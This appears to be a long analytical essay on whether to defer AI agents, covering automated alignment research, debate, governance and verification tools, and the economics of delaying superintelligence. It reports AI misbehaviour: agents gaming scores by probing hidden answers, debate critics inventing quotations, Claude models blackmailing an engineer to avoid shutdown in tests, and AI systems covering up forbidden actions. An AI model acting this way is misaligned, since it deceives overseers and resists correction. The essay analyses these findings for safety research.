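Anthropic has run the most direct tests of AI doing alignment research, and all of them used agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples and makes many mistakes. The task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performs as well as if it had learned from correct ones. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct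 labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran the experiments and read one another's findings on a shared forum.

The results transferred unevenly. The agents had developed their ideas on chat answers, and the researchers tested two of them on mathematics and programming. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but not programming. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

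The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In one case, an agent worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether its score went up. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. This does not look like sabotage, since the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given. But a reviewer who saw only the scores could have accepted worthless methods.

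A trial in August 2026 had much stronger checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Each problem had three to five tests, and an agent scored zero unless it improved on all of them. The agents never saw the test questions, a separate AI monitor read their code before each experiment, and the researchers kept another test back until the end.

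The best methods reduced all ten problems. The gains held up on the hidden test, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always in long conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When agents worked towards only one test, their methods did not carry over, which suggests the variety of tests accounts for much of the success. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same work in the hope of a luckier score.

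The agents also beat ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven problems the researchers had worked on. That comparison favours the agents, because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The test is close to what supporters of automated research want, which is for one AI to help align a stronger one. However, the audit covered only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

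These trials are good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when people have already built reliable tests. They are much weaker evidence that AI can do the conceptual work that worries Carlsmith. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too new or rare to have tests, and that others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, even with automated researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing the tests. METR's staff found the models' attempts to design tests useless.

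*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes of this kind could make people complacent. This worry is reasonable because AI will tend to solve the most easily checked problems first, and success on those is weak evidence about the rest.

Nobody has run these trials with tool AI. The same tests would protect people from a tool's bad ideas just as well. But people running the experiments themselves would test far fewer ideas, and the agents' results depended heavily on making many attempts. On average, the agents needed more than six hours of trial and error to outperform the best human idea.

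### Why mathematics is different

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, however confidently the proof is written. In the base-rate example, a checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so nearly everything it accepts is right even if nine out of ten proposed proofs are wrong. An AI can therefore be useful even if it is a very unreliable mathematician.

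Some alignment research can have the same protection. If a researcher can state a safety property as a theorem, a proof checker can verify an AI's proof of it, so people don't need to trust the AI. They still have to decide whether the theorem describes the real system. For instance, Bengio and colleagues' proof about their predictor rests on assumptions about how training works. A checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, but not that a given training run satisfies them. Proof checking is still a large gain, because reviewers can concentrate on a page of definitions and assumptions instead of the proof. It does not help with claims that nobody knows how to state precisely, such as that a model's values will stay the same as it becomes more capable.

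### Ways to improve checking

Debate is the remedy with the most experimental evidence. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one copy of the model solves a problem, another argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge decides between them. The critic may help the judge see errors it would have missed alone.

Debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also largely prevented the later decline in accuracy, which may matter more than the two extra points because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

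However, the critic needed a word limit. Without one, it learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge found persuasive. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The method worked with a limit of up to 150 words, but a critic may need more than that to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver reply in a further round made up for much of this.

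Earlier experiments with debate gave mixed results. Kenton and colleagues cite one in which debate failed to make human judges much more accurate, and another in which it helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Their own positive result concerns mathematics, and they say the most important open question is whether it carries over to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate breaks a claim into steps a judge can check one at a time, but a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, and current forms of debate have no good way to do that.

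People could build a forecasting record for an AI by asking it to predict the results of experiments and then comparing its predictions with what happened. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent events from a model's training and then asking it to forecast them. Bowkis and colleagues want to test whether models can predict groups of related events, since that requires the same skill as combining related evidence. Both are still proposals. A good record would be some reason to trust an AI's view of which alignment methods will work. But the record could cover only questions that had already been answered, and the most important question is how a more capable system will behave.

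A calibrated predictor has the same limitation. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Reviewers could learn from such a system that an impressive proposal had only a one in ten chance of working. They can measure its calibration on settled questions, but would have to assume that it was equally well calibrated on unsettled ones. Carlsmith suggests testing that assumption gradually, by training a model on easy problems, measuring how it does on harder ones that researchers can still check, and using the result to estimate its reliability on problems they cannot check. This would work only if the model was not deliberately behaving well during the tests.

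Replication can catch errors that peer review misses, but it can require a lot of computing, as the dispute over Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment shows. The original paper passed peer review at a leading conference. Chandna and colleagues at first thought it clearly demonstrated what many people in the field already believed, and they found the errors only because they tried to build on the code. Each of their corrected runs took about three days on eight specialised chips, and they lacked the resources to test the other settings.

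AI may make this kind of checking much easier. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* asked Claude Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code, and it found the shortened stories and several other possible errors. The commenter had not checked the others, so someone still had to work out which were real.

Deferral would also give people time to repeat important experiments before a company relies on the results, a benefit that the earlier formula for safety work leaves out. If replication cut the share of wrong proposals that are accepted to 5%, the share of accepted proposals that were right would rise to 67%, even with no improvement in the AI. Conceptual arguments can't be replicated this way, because people can only reread them, and the new readers often share the assumptions of those who first accepted them.

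## Using non-agentic AI to build governance capacity

Good safety research protects people only if companies have to act on it, and requiring this is largely the job of legislatures, regulators and diplomats. The fourth premise is that these institutions can use AI's help in time. Some good evidence shows that AI tools can do parts of their work, but there is much less evidence that this speeds up their decisions.

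### The case for building the tools early

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, 2025) argues that people who worry about catastrophic risks should build certain AI applications before the market does, especially ones that help people foresee dangers, agree on a response and carry it out. Companies will probably build most valuable applications soon after they become possible. But few customers will pay for a tool that checks compliance with a treaty, so a small group could make one available months or even years earlier. This approach applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to AI software. When AI is improving quickly, even a few months may change which capabilities arrive first.

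Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting training data for these tasks, adapting existing models, persuading companies to reserve computing power, and making the tools easy for officials to use and trust. A group can usually do all this without its rivals' consent, whereas a delay often needs broad agreement. The tools are therefore worth building even if nobody manages to delay agents. The essay recommends that roughly 30% of people working on existential risk focus on this now, but it reports no tests of the proposed tools.

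### Forecasting and risk assessment

A forecasting tool takes a question, such as whether a model will be able to run a cyberattack unaided by next June, and returns a probability. It doesn't need to be an agent, and Bengio's Scientist AI would be a non-agentic tool of this kind. Such forecasts could give regulators early warning, which would help because rules take a long time to write. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during negotiations.

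Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also hope that a trusted forecaster could bring rivals' expectations closer together. If one government puts the chance of disaster from the next generation of models at 2% and another at 30%, they are unlikely to agree on a delay. A forecasting tool with a long public record might narrow the gap, if both governments believed nobody had tampered with it.

A forecasting tool's track record is hard to build for rare events. If a tool gives each of twenty independent events a 5% chance, and 5% is right, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance is 10%, there is still a 12% chance of the same result. The absence of all twenty events is therefore weak evidence about whether the tool understates the danger by half. Forecasts of benchmark scores or chip sales are much easier to check, because hundreds of such questions resolve every year.

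### Mediation and negotiation

The best-tested tool for reaching agreement is the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafts several statements that the group might accept. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Members vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner, which the system then revises. The process takes about 15 minutes.

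*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later analysis of the system, attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election. The system's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but after the round of criticism it tended to give minority views too much weight. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who don't usually write in standard English, which would make their views count for less.

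The Habermas Machine is tool AI, since it writes text and people decide whether to accept it. But its participants were members of the public who could freely change their minds. Diplomats have instructions from their governments and often misstate what they would accept. Combining rankings gives people less reason to exaggerate than adding up how strongly each person feels, but some incentive remains.

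A negotiating tool could help with this by keeping each side's conditions secret. For instance, three companies might each be willing to slow down if the other two did, but none might want to admit it first. If each company told the tool its condition in confidence, the tool could report that a deal was possible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose tools that would process private information this way. The Habermas Machine experiments did not test this kind of tool.

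### Drafting and analysing rules

AI tools can also compare a draft law with existing ones, look for loopholes and estimate who would have to comply. People can do all of this by asking the tools questions, so a ban on agents would do little to limit it. This could be useful for bills like the Chip Security Act, a recent American bill that aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China by making exporters track the chips' location.

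In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal experience, found two weaknesses just by reading the bill. The bill allows compliance through "periodic" inspections, which may give a smuggler time to move the chips before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at short notice. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose its main requirement.

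A current language model could probably have found both problems in seconds. But Rehman thought it was probably too late to change the deadline, and believed industry pressure had lengthened it. Faster analysis would have helped only if it had reached the negotiators earlier and they had wanted a stricter bill.

### Verifying limits on computing power

Countries are unlikely to limit AI unless each can check that the others are complying. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an approach that starts by setting a threshold at the amount of computing power above which someone could break the agreement. Inspectors then have to account for all AI chips beyond that amount. They need to know where the chips are, how much work they do and what kind of work it is.

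A chip's location can be checked by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes time $t$ puts the chip within a distance of

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key.

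In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Within weeks, however, it announced that certain overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

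Methods for measuring what the chips do are less advanced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses sensors that estimate how much computing a data centre does, taps on its network cables, and certificates generated by the chips' own hardware that record what ran on them. Inspectors could also rerun segments of a declared training run and compare the results. If a developer has falsified 10% of the segments it reports, inspectors who rerun 20 at random have an 88% chance of catching at least one false segment.

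*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect raw evidence of what a group of chips has computed when there is no processor that both sides trust. It covers only declared chips, so inspectors would still need another way to find hidden ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that cheats will hide, for example by spreading a training run over many sites.

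Most of this work is hardware engineering, cryptography and inspection, and doesn't require AI agents. AI tools could help design the equipment and search its records. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest AI inspectors that examine secret material without leaking it. Such an inspector could read a company's code and report only whether the company complied, but both sides would have to trust whoever trained the inspector.

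These methods are well suited to enforcing a cap on computing power, such as Aguirre's, because chips and large training runs are hard to hide. They are less suited to enforcing a deferral of agents, which mainly restricts how people train and run models after the initial large training run. The same chips can run a chatbot or an agent, and measuring how much computing they do won't distinguish the two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on the initial training run, but notes that future agreements may also have to cover later training and use.

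### Hardening software with machine-checked proofs

Verification equipment runs on software, and a government that wants to cheat will look for flaws in it. Flaws also make it easier to steal a model that its developer has agreed not to release. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaws, but it used to be very slow. It took 20 person-years to prove that the seL4 operating system kernel was correct.

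*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties for 123 open-source libraries. They started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on a huge number of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input, since there are more than $10^{240}$ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. They restated the tests as claims that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them.

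Claude's no-crash proofs covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs ran to about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

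The guarantees are fairly narrow. They apply to particular test programs in a simplified model of a computer, and leave out errors from running several threads at once or from faulty hardware. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that choosing what to prove becomes the hard part as proofs get easier to produce. For treaty equipment, someone would have to write down exactly what counts as tampering.

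Of these uses, proof-writing depends most on agents. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes how Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody could approve each step of a job like that. But a proof-writing agent needs little more than a proof checker in a sealed-off computer, so a deferral could exempt it at fairly low risk.

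People also have to install the repairs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities found with Claude to 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company. Even so, maintainers are clearly falling behind, even though they can act without a legislature's approval.

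### Votes, trust and procedure

Governments have to go through more steps than software maintainers do. The EU's AI Act took more than five years to get from proposal to fines for makers of general-purpose models.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months since proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | 0 |
| Member states agree on their position | December 2022 | 20 |
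| Parliament agrees on its position | June 2023 | 26 |
| Negotiators reach a political deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 52 |
| Commission can fine the makers of those models | August 2026 | 64 |

Better analysis could have shortened only the first 40 months of this process, because the last 24 were a transition period that lawmakers wrote into the Act. If AI had halved those 40 months, the whole process would have taken 44 months instead of 64, a speedup factor of about 1.45. That is below the estimate of 1.7 for AI's effect on capability progress at Anthropic, and it optimistically assumes that AI could halve the time elected bodies spend bargaining.

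The Chip Security Act is moving faster, but no technical breakthrough caused this. When its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. A House committee passed it in March 2026, and Congress may include it in the annual defence bill this December. Its main requirement could then take effect as late as December 2027, 31 months after the bill was introduced.

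Some procedures are slow because people need to accept the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American officials, doctors and patients spent 20 years changing the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules were widely praised, partly because the people affected had helped to make them. A mediation tool could make each round of consultation much shorter. But *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that make participation democratic. People who suspect that a machine wrote their compromise may also not feel bound by it.

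### Persuasion, lobbying and surveillance

The AI tools that help regulators also help those who want to defeat regulation. A company can use AI to find loopholes in a draft regulation and argue for keeping them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person.

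The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and AI moved it another 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters on the AI's methods did not close the gap. AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

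AI seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when restricted. Whether the claims were true made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, about 21 pence compared with 7 pence of each £1 that participants could donate.

Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to take part, and few voters will spend 14 minutes texting with a campaign. A brief effect could still matter just before a vote on a bill. Because the AI only wrote messages, delaying AI agents would not prevent this kind of persuasion.

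Verification tools can also be used for surveillance. Equipment that inspects a data centre for forbidden training may expose what its ordinary customers are doing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that some coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power. They also warn that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats.

### Advice that officials cannot check

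Officials who use AI for analysis may come to depend on it without being able to tell when it is wrong. In the persuasion experiments, participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. An official who finds a briefing informative therefore has little evidence that it is accurate.

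As with alignment research, this matters most for judgments that people must rely on before anyone can test them, such as whether a treaty will hold. Regulators would therefore need staff who could do the analysis themselves. If a tool replaced those staff, nobody would be able to check its advice.

### What a crisis changes

Supporters of early tool-building can reply that legislatures sometimes move much faster than the EU did on the AI Act. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after its introduction. Officials wrote it quickly partly because they had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. In an AI emergency, governments would likewise depend on whatever was ready.

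AI tools could greatly reduce the work of that preparation. Officials could draft laws for dozens of possible emergencies and use the tools to look for flaws in each, long before any legislature had time to debate them. But some things can't be produced in a week, even with excellent AI. Manufacturers have to build security features into chips before selling them, inspectors need access agreements, and a forecasting tool needs a record of forecasts on questions resolved over several years before rival governments will trust it. The case for early funding is strongest for these, because AI can speed up drafting and analysis at the last minute.

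If holding back agents prevents the serious accidents that might prompt legislation, legislators will feel less pressure to act during the delay. Misuse of non-agentic tools might still alarm them, but otherwise much of the governance work would have to proceed at its usual pace.

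## What would have to be finished before agents are released

The fifth premise, that the window is long enough, depends on how much work has to be finished in that time. Supporters of delay disagree widely about this. Some of their conditions for ending the delay might take a few years to meet, while others could take decades or prove impossible.

### Rival exit conditions

Aguirre asks for a guarantee of safety. Under his licensing scheme, a developer who wants to train a system that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence must first get a national authority to approve its safety and security plan. Before release, the developer must also submit a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. In it, the developer must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below a level that regulators choose, and show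 that the system is secure against hackers, resists misuse, shares human values and has an off switch that nobody can remove. Systems that exceed his caps on computing power would stay banned until countries agreed to raise the caps, perhaps once developers could prove such systems safe.

How long this would take depends on the level of risk that regulators accept, which Aguirre leaves open. Developers might never meet the condition for superintelligence. Aguirre thinks it is close to a mathematical fact that people cannot control a superintelligence, though he has some hope for systems built very carefully by entirely different methods.

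In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 50,000 people have signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

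The statement sets no threshold for either condition. It leaves open which scientists count and how many must agree, and its signatories describe its aim in quite different ways. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bengio goes further and wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through its own aims or through misuse. Regulators could probably define adequate measures within a few years, but nobody knows whether the design Bengio describes is possible.

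Public support may depend largely on what scientists conclude. In a US poll the institute released with the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current, unregulated development. The statement covers AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, so it would allow agents below that level but ban a superintelligent tool.

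Carlsmith wants continuing restraint rather than a single pause that ends once researchers have solved the problem. An independent body would have to approve a new safety case before each new level of capability. These cases should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The standard could change over time. For instance, regulators might accept weaker evidence from developers who follow the rules if unapproved projects were catching up.

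This approach spreads out the delay. Suppose developers pass through six levels and need six extra months to make each one safe. The delays add up to three years, but nobody has to sustain a three-year halt, and researchers have a more capable system to study at each level. Carlsmith sees tool AI as a temporary stage. Making it the permanent limit would require permanent enforcement, and he thinks giving up the main benefits of superintelligence forever could itself be a catastrophe.

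The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect to need far longer, because they think current methods will not be enough and want to make people smarter before anyone attempts alignment. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty they propose has no end date.

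Carlsmith expects Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to learn how to enhance human intelligence and then produce enhanced people, who would do the alignment research at the speed of a human brain. Copying a human brain into software would remove that speed limit, but Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up the biology and neuroscience, but a ban as broad as the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would rule out much of that help. On their view, a delay of a few years would be far too short.

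### Alignment science in late 2026

Developers are getting better at reducing bad behaviour that they can test for. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. To reduce this misbehaviour, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate only fell from 22% of tests to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

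Another kind of training used conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice and gets a thoughtful answer. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations had the same effect as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the test. The conversations also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit, while the examples modelled on the test did not.

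This is encouraging for a tool period, because the AI in these conversations only gave advice, yet the training changed how the model acted as an agent. But the original failure is discouraging. Kutasov and colleagues blame it mainly on safety training that was almost entirely chat, which had been good enough for chatbots but did not prepare the models to act as agents. The researchers could tell which chat training would carry over only because they had agents to test. A deferral that kept agents out of laboratories as well as the market would prevent such tests.

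Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment training and still adopt different values, because they had earlier learned from different documents about the model's intended character. Developers can use such documents to influence how alignment training generalises. The result also means that good behaviour on the training examples is not enough to tell which values a model has learned.

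Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 2026 update from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that trying to shape Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May result, since Kutasov and colleagues found their successful method after trying others that generalized poorly. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may catch less by reading what it writes.

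The team used to aim at a full understanding of how models work, but it now concentrates on research likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Aguirre wants people to have a deep scientific understanding of AI before they choose to build anything more powerful. Two leading teams have turned away from the most ambitious version of the research toward that understanding, though both changes may well be sensible responses to fast progress.

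Nobody can yet give the kind of guarantee he asks for. If an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times, but only in situations like those they tested. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic, and they call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem". Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did well on failures that existing tests can measure, but in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

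Scientists have not reached a consensus either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Carlsmith's condition is easier to meet for now, because a safety case can rest partly on what a model cannot do. In May, Kutasov and colleagues judged that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. As models improve, developers will no longer be able to make that argument and will need evidence about the models' aims.

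### The cost of waiting for people alive today

A fixed standard such as a guarantee or a consensus doesn't account for what people lose while they wait. Bostrom starts from that loss, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

His paper considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk up to about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, compared with 40 without launching.

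People can also launch later, when the risk is lower. Let $p$ be the current risk that a launch kills everyone. In Bostrom's basic model, further waiting is worthwhile as long as

$$\text{yearly fall in } p \;>\; m_0(1-p) - m_1 \;\approx\; 2.5\% \times (1-p)$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40) and $m_1$ is the much lower rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). Each year of waiting costs a person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. The factor $1-p$ appears because that person loses the long life only if the launch would have succeeded. A high risk is therefore not enough to justify waiting. What matters most is how many percentage points of risk each year of delay removes.

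The table applies his formula to a launch that starts out with a 50% risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If safety progress is very slow, waiting achieves so little that it is better to launch immediately. A fairly early launch is also better if progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work. In most of the cases considered, the best delay is under ten years.

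Other assumptions change the length of the delay more than they change the general pattern. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less. The delay should be shorter if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. Old, ill and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst off would also shorten the delay.

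Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the dangerous system but before they release it, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its help. He suggests that progress would be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year after that, and then much slower. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly but delaying its release. In some scenarios in his model, the best policy includes speeding up the earlier development.

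If he is right, a ban on building agents delays the wrong step, and it would be better to let developers build agents in sealed laboratories but delay releasing them. Aguirre would object that building first is more dangerous, because a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. He therefore wants the strictest checks to come before training. The disagreement is partly about whether a laboratory can keep a finished agent contained for a year, and past escapes by agents support Aguirre's view.

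In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum version of the paper, he adds that he had also planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future, but set that analysis aside.

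### The break-even rate

Carlsmith does the calculation for both present people and humanity as a whole. For present people, he uses a yearly death rate of 0.75%, since about 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. He thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is much too high. The figures differ partly because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over 40 years, while most people alive today face a low risk now and a much higher one in old age. The lower figure is therefore more accurate for a delay of a few years than for one of several decades.

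For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. That is about 10% over a century, somewhat above the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove both dangers completely, which is generous to the case for haste. He concludes that a delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

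For example, suppose the risk from AI is 20% today and would be 19.5% after a year's work. A person now alive has an 80% chance of reaching a good future if the launch happens today. If it happens in a year, that person must first survive the year, so the chance falls to 0.9925 × 0.805, or 79.9%. For humanity as a whole, the chance rises from 80% to 0.999 × 0.805, or 80.4%. Waiting is therefore slightly worse for that person but better for humanity.

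The break-even rate is roughly the background rate multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. The last row of the table shows what happens if other dangers become ten times as great.

| Whose survival | Background risk per year | Break-even fall in AI risk, if it is now 50% | Break-even fall, if it is now 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alive today, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 1.25 points | 2 points |
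| People alive today, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 0.05 points | 0.08 points |
| Humanity as a whole, greater danger | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |

In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a one-year pause cuts the chance of losing control by 60 percentage points. Even if that estimate is 20 times too high, the pause passes every test in the table. The first year or two of a well-used delay is therefore easy to justify if the danger is close to that large. Later years are harder to justify because researchers will probably have solved the easiest problems by then.

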